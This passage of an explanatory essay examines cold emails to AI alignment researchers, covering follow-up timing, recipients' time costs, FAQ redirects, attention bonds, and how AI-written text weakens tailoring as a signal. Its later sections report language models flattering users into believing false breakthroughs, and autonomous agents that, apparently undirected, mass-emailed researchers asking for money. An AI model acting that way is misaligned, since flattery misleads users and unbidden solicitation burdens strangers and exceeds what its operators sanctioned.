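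### Reminders

Recipients who give advice on following up generally accept one reminder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers, says on his website that people who get no reply can try again, because the first email may have got lost, but should give up if he doesn't answer the second. Stanford University also tells its students to follow up with a silent professor, who may be busy or away, or may have missed the message.

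A reminder may matter most with people who never return to old email. Nanda has written that he usually either answers an email immediately or never looks at it again. If he opens a learner's email at a bad moment, only a reminder will bring it back to his attention.

The results of sending reminders look encouraging. After two weeks, Cooper and colleagues sent a reminder to 50 authors who hadn't answered. Fourteen replied with answers, and two more answered after asking for details. Those 16 made up 42% of all the answers the project received. A reminder typically took 39 seconds to send.

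In the stroke study by Godolphin and colleagues, 36% of the authors who had ignored the first email answered the reminder. In another medical review, which Godolphin and colleagues cite, the share of authors who had responded rose from 23% after one request to 55% after two. In all three projects, reminders got replies at roughly the same rate as first emails, or a higher one. That would make a reminder about as useful to a learner as an email to a new person, for much less work.

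No project randomised its reminders, so some late repliers might have replied without one, though in Cooper and colleagues' case this was probably rare. The authors who answered the original email without any queries all did so within a week, and the reminders didn't go out until a week after that. A bigger concern is that these senders were university researchers working on published reviews, so a learner's reminder will probably prompt fewer replies.

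The timing of a follow-up seems to be flexible. Sauermann and Roach (2013), in *Increasing web survey response rates in innovation research*, randomised several features of survey invitations to more than 24,000 scientists and engineers. According to IntoTheMinds' *The Effect of Reminders on Online Survey Participation*, they found no significant difference between sending the first reminder after 7 days and after 21. Two weeks is a sensible default. When following up, Godolphin and colleagues put a short note above the text of their original email, which saves the recipient from searching for it.

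After one unanswered reminder, it makes more sense to try another author than to write a third time. In the stroke study, 29 of the first-choice authors ignored two emails, so the researchers wrote to a second author of each trial. Six of these second authors answered the first email and four more answered a reminder, about a third in total. A third email to the original authors would probably have drawn fewer replies, though the study didn't test that.

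### What silence means

A sender can learn very little from a single unanswered email. In the data experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 11,690 delivered emails got no reply, and the tracking software recorded 6,522 of them (56%) as never opened. The true share may be lower, since some email programs block this kind of tracking, but much of the silence had nothing to do with the emails' content beyond the subject line.

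Silence from someone who opened the email isn't necessarily a judgement either. Most of the authors who opened the request also ignored it, though they had promised to share their data. The professor who wrote the University of Maryland's *How to email a professor* calls dealing with email "ruthless triage" and doesn't promise to answer it. The guide works through a real message that a student in the professor's own lab sent to another professor, who ignored it. Someone can also be willing to talk but bad at replying. Evan Murphy, an AI safety researcher, writes on his forum profile that he is happy to connect with people interested in alignment but is "not always great at responding."

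Vinitsky thinks an unanswered email almost never damages the sender's reputation, though learners sometimes worry that it has. In his view, recipients either reply or forget the email, and they hold it against the sender only if it was obnoxious or the sender gets angry about not getting a reply. But he is describing reasonable, individual emails, and a researcher who has received the same template three times may well remember the sender's name.

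An unanswered email may still be useful to the recipient. Yudkowsky says he always appreciates bug reports, even when he doesn't reply. If Marek later finds a mistake in the original paper, he should tell its authors, including any who didn't answer his first question.

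## What do these emails cost the researchers who receive them?

Blekhman (2026), a biology professor, reports in *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email* that he regularly gets 20 emails a day from people who want to join his lab, and that AI wrote almost all of them. At one minute each, 20 emails a day take 80 hours over 240 working days, or two full working weeks. At ten minutes each, they take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

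No alignment researcher seems to have published a count of the cold emails they receive. Neel Nanda's remark that he gets more email than he can answer could mean five a day or fifty. A researcher who gets three cold emails each working day would spend about 12 hours a year on them at one minute each, or 120 hours at ten minutes each.

Few people would treat every email alike. Over a year of 240 working days, someone who gets 20 a day, dismisses 18 of them in a minute each and takes ten minutes over each of the other two would spend 152 hours on them, or nearly four working weeks. Lynch, the software blogger, counts a 30-minute call as about 90 minutes, because he likes long, unbroken blocks of work and needs time to prepare for the call and unwind from it. At that rate, one call a week takes 72 hours a year.

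There is little sign that alignment researchers used to mind email much. For *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a project at the organisation Nonlinear interviewed ten researchers about their jobs. Only one, Alex Turner, listed email among his least favourite parts, and he meant emails and meetings that "aren't very important", which he said he could minimise. Others complained about being stuck on a problem, dealing with bureaucracy or getting the font sizes right on their figures. The ten weren't a random sample, and at least one of the interviews dates from early 2022, so the answers may be different now.

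### FAQs and standard replies

About a decade ago, Andrew Critch, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wrote in *From math grad school to AI alignment* that he got a lot of email from people with strong mathematical backgrounds, mostly PhD students at top universities. He said that neither he nor most of his colleagues could mentor everyone who asked. His advice to readers was to start "incubating yourself" by reading the basic arguments and three to ten technical papers, then either publishing at a top machine learning conference or developing their own technical ideas. If their writing impressed a research group, that would be a good time to ask for a visit.

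Critch also has an FAQ page that he sends to people as a reply. It opens with an apology and the hope that it is "better than no response at all." It covers what to study, where to find his general advice on learning mathematics and other subjects, and how to get involved with CHAI. On what to study, it links to a bibliography that his team compiled, followed by "Good luck!" On his contact page, Critch lists separate addresses for work, personal and press messages, and says that he generally avoids email and prefers the telephone.

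Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used to try to give at least ten minutes to anyone who emailed him questions, which is at the high end of the calculation above. He expected that he couldn't keep this up for much longer, so he wrote a public FAQ with the answers he would otherwise have given individually, and warned that he wasn't very confident in them.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had sent too many people his standard reply, which directs requests for mentorship to MATS, and that he should put it prominently on his website. A May 2026 copy of the site, in Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, includes the reply and an apology to people who write and get no answer.

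A researcher can also use a redirect to answer questions about a single paper. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University and Anthropic, explains on his page *Advising and Admissions* that he wrote one of his papers during an internship at Google and couldn't take the code with him, but that a co-author has some notes to share. People who want the code can learn this without emailing him.

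### Why reasonable emails add up to a problem

A sender who reuses an old email needs a few minutes at most to write a new one, and sending it takes almost no effort. The email takes up the recipient's attention even when she decides not to answer, because she has to read some of it to decide.

Suppose a researcher sets aside 30 minutes a day for strangers. Reading an email takes her one minute, and answering it takes another four. If she gets six a day, she can answer them all. If she gets 20, reading them takes 20 minutes, which leaves time for two or three answers. If she gets 30, reading them takes the whole half hour, and she has no time to answer any.

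| Emails a day | Minutes spent reading | Answers she has time for | Each sender's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, and real people cope better than this. Like the Yahoo users, a researcher would probably write more replies on busy days. She would also start skimming, or delete emails after reading the subject line. But skimming makes her more likely to miss the good ones.

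This can happen even when every sender acts reasonably. A learner who might save a month by sending one email should probably send it, even with a 10% chance of a reply. He has no reason to consider that his email takes a minute of the researcher's time away from the other people who wrote to her, and he can't see how many there are. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who had no say in the decision.

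Vague emails add to the burden. *Tips for asking people for things* describes a conference where its author got enough requests to fill essentially all of his free time. He tried to pick the ones where he could do the most good, but most lacked the detail he needed to judge, so he declined them after spending some of his attention on them.

### Putting a price on attention

One response is to charge for attention. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that a stranger must put down before a first message gets through. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. People the recipient already corresponds with pay nothing.

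Unlike with a postage stamp, a sender who posts a bond expects to get his money back if he thinks his message will be welcome. If the bond is $5 and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher will keep it, the email costs him 50 cents on average. He will send it if having it read is worth more to him than the 50 cents and the trouble of writing it.

Suppose that Dr Hahn, the invented researcher from the earlier example, sets a $5 bond, and that reading an email takes $2 worth of her time. Three people are thinking of writing to her.

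| Email | Value to the sender | Value to Dr Hahn | Chance she keeps the bond | Average payment | Sent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's question about his failed replication | $20 | $10 | 10% | $0.50 | Yes |
| A request for career advice | $15 | $0 | 80% | $4.00 | Yes |
| A template sent to 500 researchers | $0.50 | $0 | 100% | $5.00 | No |

Without the bond, all three would write. The sender of the template would gain $250 and take up $1,000 worth of his 500 recipients' time. With the bond, he would lose $2,500 if every recipient charged him $5, so he doesn't send it.

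The career question is worth $15 to the learner and nothing to Dr Hahn, and it costs her only $2 to read. A perfect spam filter based on her preferences would delete it, which would be a waste. With the bond, the learner pays her $4 on average and both come out ahead. Loder and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a bond therefore does more good overall than even a perfect filter. The payment covers only reading, though. If a useful answer takes half an hour, $4 won't persuade many researchers to write one.

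Recipients also have an incentive to charge too much. In the simplest version of the model, the best average payment for society equals the cost of reading a message minus its average value to the recipient. Suppose again that reading a message costs a recipient $2, that the average message is worth nothing to her, and that the value to senders is spread evenly between $0 and $20. The best payment is then $2, which deters a tenth of the senders, but she would make the most money by charging $11, which deters more than half. The formula gives a negative price if the average stranger's email is worth more to her than the time it takes to read, in which case everyone would be better off if she paid people to write.

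### Who could afford to write?

The model measures value by what people are willing to pay, not by how badly they need an answer. Ten $5 bonds tie up $50. A software engineer in San Francisco wouldn't notice, but an unemployed graduate in Lagos might not write at all. Beginners are also the worst at judging whether a question is good, so they would find it hardest to predict whether they would get their money back. The recipient alone decides whether to keep the bond, so if some professors ignore emails because of the sender's name, some might also keep the money more often for the same reason.

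Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Robert Kraut and others in which charging for email made senders more selective and led them to send fewer messages. But recipients didn't treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable, so a learner who paid might not have seemed any more serious. John Levine, writing about attention bonds on his blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, thought such a system would cost billions of dollars to build and be a constant source of fraud.

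Asking senders for effort is fairer than charging them money. On the page *Mentoring*, a Stanford AI researcher asks people to read Rylan Schaeffer's advice on cold emails and to include a string of 15 letters and digits that shows they have read the page. This takes a graduate in Lagos about as long as an engineer in San Francisco. Loder and colleagues point out that tests of this kind take effort from the sender without compensating the recipient, but here the sender also reads some good advice, which may improve the email. Software can copy the string too, which weakens the test.

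### What researchers get in return

Cold emails can be very valuable to their recipients. Blekhman recruited essentially every postdoc in his lab, and most of the graduate students and staff, through the informal emails that his website invites. Choosing those people is among the most important things he does as a professor, so spending even 80 hours a year on these emails might be worthwhile if it brought him one excellent postdoc. He can no longer bring himself to read most of them, so he risks missing a strong candidate.

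Alignment researchers who hire through programmes have less to gain from strangers' emails. Nanda has worked with about 60 people through MATS, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, and doesn't need cold emails to find more. But he also attributes much of his career to what he calls "luck surface area", which includes sometimes saying yes so that people bring him things. A researcher who stops reading strangers' emails loses some of those chances, and may also miss corrections to her work, one of the few kinds of cold email that Lynch says benefit him.

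Nanda doesn't regard most requests as much of an imposition, either. In his advice to conference-goers, he wrote that most busy people can receive and decline a well-written message with little effort, and that it helps them to hear from someone they want to meet. This is plausible for the kind of message he recommends, which takes seconds to skim. Long or vague emails take more effort, and some people dislike saying no even when it's quick.

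The most detailed case for answering strangers comes from outside alignment. Anschell estimates in *Strangers calling* that over three years he had calls or meetings with about 550 people, many of them looking for work in international development, and exchanged messages with about 1,000. About 10% followed up with news or questions, and about 40% said they felt more motivated to keep applying, though he admits this is a polite thing to say. He hadn't seen a case where a conversation was clearly a major cause of a career change.

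Anschell still thinks the time is well spent. If one 15-minute call in a thousand led someone into a valuable career, each such career would take 250 hours of calls, or about six working weeks. We can't tell from his own record whether the rate is that high. Even if it were, 550 calls would have a 58% chance of producing no successes, and he might not hear about a success anyway.

Anschell's argument is also weaker for senior alignment researchers, who have less time. He describes his own job as junior and accepts that very busy people may have better things to do. He suggests that they keep a polite refusal and a list of resources ready to paste, so that replying takes a few seconds.

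### Does a redirect help the learner?

A learner who asks what to study probably loses little by getting a link to an FAQ. A good FAQ contains more thought than a busy person would put into a single reply, and it reaches people who were too shy to write. A link is also better than silence, because the learner knows the email arrived and can stop waiting. But FAQs go out of date. Critch's advice to mathematicians is from about 2016, and a learner who followed its reading list today would miss nearly everything researchers have learned about large language models.

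General advice is also a poor substitute for supervision. *Notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* describes how its author, who had been doing weekly exercises with other beginners, was told by a senior researcher that only one-to-one time with a mentor would work. If that's right, "incubating yourself" will not get most people very far. The author also worried that mentors might choose people by credentials, and pointed to Critch's remark about PhD students from top universities. If Critch had to turn those students away, someone with no university had little chance.

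Redirecting people to MATS is fairer than that in some ways. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda welcomes applicants with any level of experience and says that five of his eight scholars in an earlier round had hardly any background in his kind of research. An application also lets a learner show far more than an email does, and someone who is rejected can try again. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them got through the early stages.

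But the programme suits only some of the people who write. According to MATS (2025), Nanda's applicants for summer 2026 had to apply by 23 December. About 32 would get a five-week online phase in February, and about eight of them would go on to twelve weeks in person from June. A programmer with a mortgage may not be able to leave a job for that. MATS planned to make its offers for the January 2027 programme by mid-November, so someone who asked for mentorship in late November would have to wait for a later round. Applicants must also name referees. References from AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with selection, and an unaffiliated learner is unlikely to have one.

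So a redirect is a reasonable answer to a request for mentorship, which most researchers would have to refuse anyway, but a bad answer to Marek's question about the original runs, which no careers FAQ covers. If several learners ask Dr Hahn the same question, she could post the answer once, next to the paper's code.

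## How has AI-written email changed the exchange?

AI has made it easy to write an email that looks as if someone worked on it, so some recipients no longer take such emails seriously. Blekhman, the biology professor who gets 20 emails a day from people who want to join his lab, says the number rose substantially over the past year. He now warns on his recruiting page that emails "clearly" written by AI are unlikely to get a reply. He generally likes AI, so his reluctance to read these emails surprised him.

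He gives five reasons. The sender spent almost no time on the email, so he sees no reason to spend time on it. The emails all look alike and hide the sender's voice. Writing makes people ask themselves why they want to join this particular lab, and someone who had AI write the email probably didn't ask. He can't tell whether anyone has checked what the email says about the sender's background, or whether the sender has read his latest paper. And the email is usually all he knows about the person, so he learns only that they gave an important task to AI to avoid a little effort.

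These are good reasons when the sender wants a place in a lab, because the professor may have to invest years in that person. They are weaker for Marek's question about whether any of the original runs collapsed into code. Dr Hahn doesn't need to know how long he spent on the wording, and she can answer without trusting anything he says about himself.

Two days after Blekhman's post, Matias (2026), a scientist who does participatory research, complained about emails from prospective PhD students that contained ChatGPT tracking codes. These are probably the tags ChatGPT adds to web links, which remain when someone pastes the link. He says he disregards such outreach when making decisions, so the emails may not have hurt the students' chances. He is sad that people feel pressured to treat one of the most important intellectual relationships of their lives that way.

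In *How to Email a Professor and Actually Get a Response*, a computer science professor who gets hundreds of such emails says some are so heavily edited with ChatGPT that it's impossible to tell which ideas are the student's. Other students copy phrases from the professor's latest abstract and call the work "resonating", which people could do long before ChatGPT. The professor sends a generic reply to both kinds or throws them away.

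### Why a tailored email used to mean something

An email that discussed the recipient's work used to take time to write, so people who didn't care rarely bothered. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) warns that AI may make written messages seem to take less effort and be less credible. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a cybersecurity firm where AI cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At those speeds, 500 tailored emails would take about 6 hours instead of 125. In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the novelist Sloan reports a sharp rise in emails that seem to come from a single instruction to find 500 people and write to each of them. Sending emails this way would take the sender a few minutes.

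Suppose 100 people write to a researcher, and 20 of them are serious. Before AI, 16 of the serious senders and 8 of the others tailored their emails, so two thirds of the tailored emails came from serious people. With AI, all 20 serious senders and 60 of the others send tailored emails, and the share falls to a quarter. These numbers are invented, but they show why a learner who writes every word herself also loses out, since her email looks like the other 79 tailored ones.

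### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from a job market. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs, gave subscribers to its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a cover letter for a specific job. Employers couldn't see who had the button or who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They scored how tailored each letter was by how many distinctive words it shared with the job post.

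Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact a bidder for a private conversation (a "callback") when the letter was better tailored. A letter one standard deviation above average in tailoring had a callback rate about 0.5 percentage points higher, when roughly 7% of all bids got a callback. After the launch, that gap was only about 0.24 points, a fall of 52%, or 51% in the earlier version that Blekhman cites.

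The link weakened even for letters written without the button.

| Letters sent after the launch | Fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks | Fall in the link between tailoring and job offers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 101% |
| Written without the button | 36% | 78% |
| Written with the button | 70% | 122% |

A fall of more than 100% means better-tailored letters did slightly worse. Cui and colleagues conclude that employers discounted tailoring in general. But GPT-4 had come out a month before the button, so a chatbot may have written some of the letters in the middle row, and employers may have noticed. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% for employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch, compared with 28.5% for the rest.

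Cui and colleagues compared workers who had access to the button with workers who didn't. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and people who had written generic letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by about 5%, but that result didn't hold up in their robustness checks. The 51% rise in callbacks for users quoted in Narayanan's compilation comes from an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports a 44% rise and describes it as only suggestive.

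Employers also relied more on the site's reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs and reviews. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. The share of jobs that employers filled didn't change noticeably.

### How a researcher's inbox differs

These employers want to hire somebody, so they have a reason to find another way to choose, whereas an alignment researcher can stop reading email from strangers.

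Recipients also have no reputation score for a sender. The nearest equivalents are publications, affiliation and mutual contacts, and an unaffiliated learner has few of these. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but often disguised weak work in AI-assisted papers. It warns that editors and reviewers may fall back on authors' pedigree and institution. If recipients of cold email do the same, the penalty for having no university affiliation will grow. The experiments on affiliation may understate that penalty, since most of them predate the flood that Blekhman describes. Finished work can also stand in for a reputation score, but only if the recipient opens the link.

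Freelancer.com limits how often people can apply. Free members got 6 bids a month and subscribers to the cheapest plan with the button got 100, which may be why the number of applications didn't jump. Email has no comparable limit. Research grants may be a closer parallel. Twelve funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), though some of that rise may have other causes.

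### Claimed breakthroughs

Some learners write to announce a discovery made with an AI model. By September 2025 this was common enough that eggsyntax (2025) warned, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, that many more people had been fooled than had made real breakthroughs. In a typical case, the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area, and a model has assured them over a long conversation that their idea is important. The idea often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive" and "quantum". The person may also wonder why nobody they contact responds, which eggsyntax counts as another reason to check whether the breakthrough is real.

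The post recommends three steps:

1. Give a write-up to a leading model that has no memory of the earlier conversations, and decide beforehand how much weight to put on its answer. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis and doesn't reveal that the work is the user's own, because models tend to validate their users.
2. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out to be false, register publicly what it predicts, and run the experiment.
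3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the model's evaluation, the data and the analysis, and only then ask people for feedback.

The second step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. A commenter objected that it doesn't fit plenty of other science either, such as observational studies and new explanations of known results. The commenter would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that readers who had been fooled would decide their ideas were exempt.

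Something like that happened to one reader, who was deep in such a project when the post appeared. The warning signs matched the project closely, and the reader felt "crushed and humiliated". But the work was theoretical and AI had only helped to organise it, so the reader half decided that the warning didn't apply and carried on. None of the experts the reader contacted replied. The reader guessed that they were swamped with nonsense that looked much like the reader's own work, and didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good. That left writing a paper for peer review, since reviewers would be obliged to evaluate it.

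Neither this account nor the experts' silence shows whether the ideas were any good. A researcher who gets many such emails can't check them all, so even a correct one is likely to go unanswered.

Some of the discussion under the post is out of date, because AI has since proved major theorems, including some that had been open for decades. One commenter had thought language models couldn't produce or verify novel ideas, and that people could use them productively only on very easy tasks, where precision didn't matter, or for work they could have done themselves. A researcher can no longer dismiss a claim just because AI helped produce it, a point eggsyntax had already made in 2025. But a model that can prove a theorem can also help someone write a convincing paper with no substance, so these proofs don't help much in judging any particular email.

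A machine-checked proof helps much more. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms. The recipient can then skip the proof without having to trust the author or the AI, but she still has to check that the formal statement matches the email's claim and that the author hasn't assumed the hard part. For a short, familiar statement, this could take minutes instead of weeks.

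Most claims in alignment are about how models behave, and no proof can settle those. The closest thing to a proof is a result that anyone can reproduce from the sender's code and data, ideally with one command. The recipient can run the code herself or have an AI agent do it. Reproducing the result shows that the sender didn't invent it, but not that it means what the sender thinks. Marek's 46 answers in Python could be reproducible and still be caused by a formatting mistake.

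### What AI can do for a learner

A learner has good reason to use AI before sending an email. Their ideas may be excellent even if their English is bad, but a recipient who spends a few seconds on the email may notice only the English. In July 2026, a columnist in The Express Tribune reported that students in Pakistan used AI to keep grammatical errors out of their emails and letters, and that some said their professors strongly encouraged it. The columnist thought the students should improve their English instead, which is reasonable advice for the long run but doesn't help someone who wants to write this week.

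AI help changes how readers see a writer. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, and AI models produced versions that the writers could edit. Readers who didn't know which texts were AI-assisted thought the writers who had used AI were more educated and more confident. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI help. If some professors ignore emails because a foreign name makes them doubt the sender's English, fluent text might help, though nobody seems to have tested this with cold emails.

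A learner can also use AI as a critic by giving a model the draft, saying that a stranger sent it, and asking what the recipient would need to know and why she might not answer. Another commenter on eggsyntax's post suggested asking a model who the experts on a problem are and what each would say about the project. The simulated responses won't be perfect, but they can show the learner obvious objections before a real expert has to raise them.

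Learners can often get their answer from a model instead of sending the email. A model can explain a paper's method, search for related work, and read a learner's training code line by line. If Marek had asked one to compare his prompt format with the paper's published examples, it would probably have found his mistake in minutes. This kind of help used to come mainly from a supervisor, so AI narrows the gap between students and unaffiliated learners. But the model may be wrong, and a beginner will have more trouble noticing that than a supervisor would.

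But a model can't reveal whether Dr Hahn's unpublished runs collapsed into code, give Marek a job, or vouch for him to a colleague. Schaeffer's 2023 advice to ask about details that only the recipient understands is therefore even better now, because a question that a model could have answered looks lazier than it did then. The average email may also get worse. If careful learners get more of their answers from AI and write less often, a larger share of the remaining emails will come from careless senders.

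### Can recipients tell polishing from replacing?

Blekhman accepts using AI to improve something the sender wrote, but objects to using it to replace the writing and thinking. This is a sensible rule for senders. It is much harder for recipients to apply, because they see only the finished email.

Most people can't reliably recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people or AI had written self-presentations. They were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Academics do little better. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. A lecturer with that record who deleted every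 email she took for AI-written would lose 36% of those written by people.

Alignment researchers are probably better than most people at recognizing AI-written text, because they use AI models constantly. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five frequent users misclassified only one of 300 articles. A researcher skimming a short email has less text to go on and no other judges to correct her mistakes, but she may well spot an email that came straight from a chatbot.

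AI editing is harder to detect than AI writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts, AI-written texts and human texts edited by AI. They measured 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary. A simple classifier using these features separated AI-written from human text with over 90% accuracy for most models. Edited text had a different profile from AI-written text and was much harder to tell from unedited human writing. This supports Blekhman's view that the two uses differ. But the texts were mostly of kinds such as encyclopedia articles and abstracts, and a classifier judged them, so the study doesn't show that a person could see the difference in an email.

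Detection software isn't a good way to filter these emails. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), detectors classified an average of 46% of human texts polished by one model as AI-generated, and 23% of those polished by another. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing, and some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores while others gave them lower ones. A researcher who relied on detectors would sometimes reject people because they had their English corrected.

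AI polishing can also change more than the sender intended. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points out of 100 when the model received only the writer's level of agreement with a statement. When it received the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, the shift was still 6 points. Weak writers changed the most, which made everyone sound more alike. Writers could edit the AI's version but did so only 23% of the time. The Freelancer.com users also spent little time on edits, sending over three quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

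Röttger and colleagues also found that readers who didn't know AI was involved trusted AI-assisted writers more. But in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers who did know saw it as a sign of laziness, and they judged more harshly when AI had written a larger share. So AI help hurts the learner if the reader notices it, and alignment researchers are among the people most likely to notice.

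The safest course is for a learner to write the email herself, ask the model to correct only the grammar, and then undo any change that makes her sound unlike herself or claims more than she meant. Checking the changes takes a few minutes for an email as short as Marek's. A small mistake in English is unlikely to stop Dr Hahn from answering yes or no.

### When the sender is an AI agent

Some cold emails now come from AI agents, programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions on their own. In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received a thoughtful email about one of his recent papers. In the second paragraph, the sender identified itself as a language model running as an autonomous agent. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, a Stanford student, Alexander Yue, later said he had created it.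 He had written the agent in 306 lines of code, given it memory, web access and a limited budget, and told it to decide what to do. It also emailed one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. Only Shevlin replied, and the agent couldn't read his reply, perhaps because of an error.

By September such emails were a nuisance. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, said he had received about 40 in a week from agents on a platform called iLands. In nearly all of them the agent opened by mentioning his research, and in most it asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. The platform's founder apologised, said nobody had directed the agents to do this, and added a way to unsubscribe.

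It is often unclear how independent such agents are, though this makes little difference to the recipient. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier published two emails from senders who called themselves autonomous agents. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an agent, Schneier replied "Possibly."

Agents are a particular problem for learners because they imitate the kind of email that advisers recommend, one that mentions a recent paper, engages with its argument and asks a specific question. Learners can also have agents send emails for them, and Blekhman worries that some candidates don't know an agent has written to his lab. Shevlin expects everyone to get highly personalised emails from bots, and told Fast Company that he might need his own agent to filter them. If alignment researchers also use agents to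 filter their email, an AI model will read a learner's message first, as already happens with applications to MATS.
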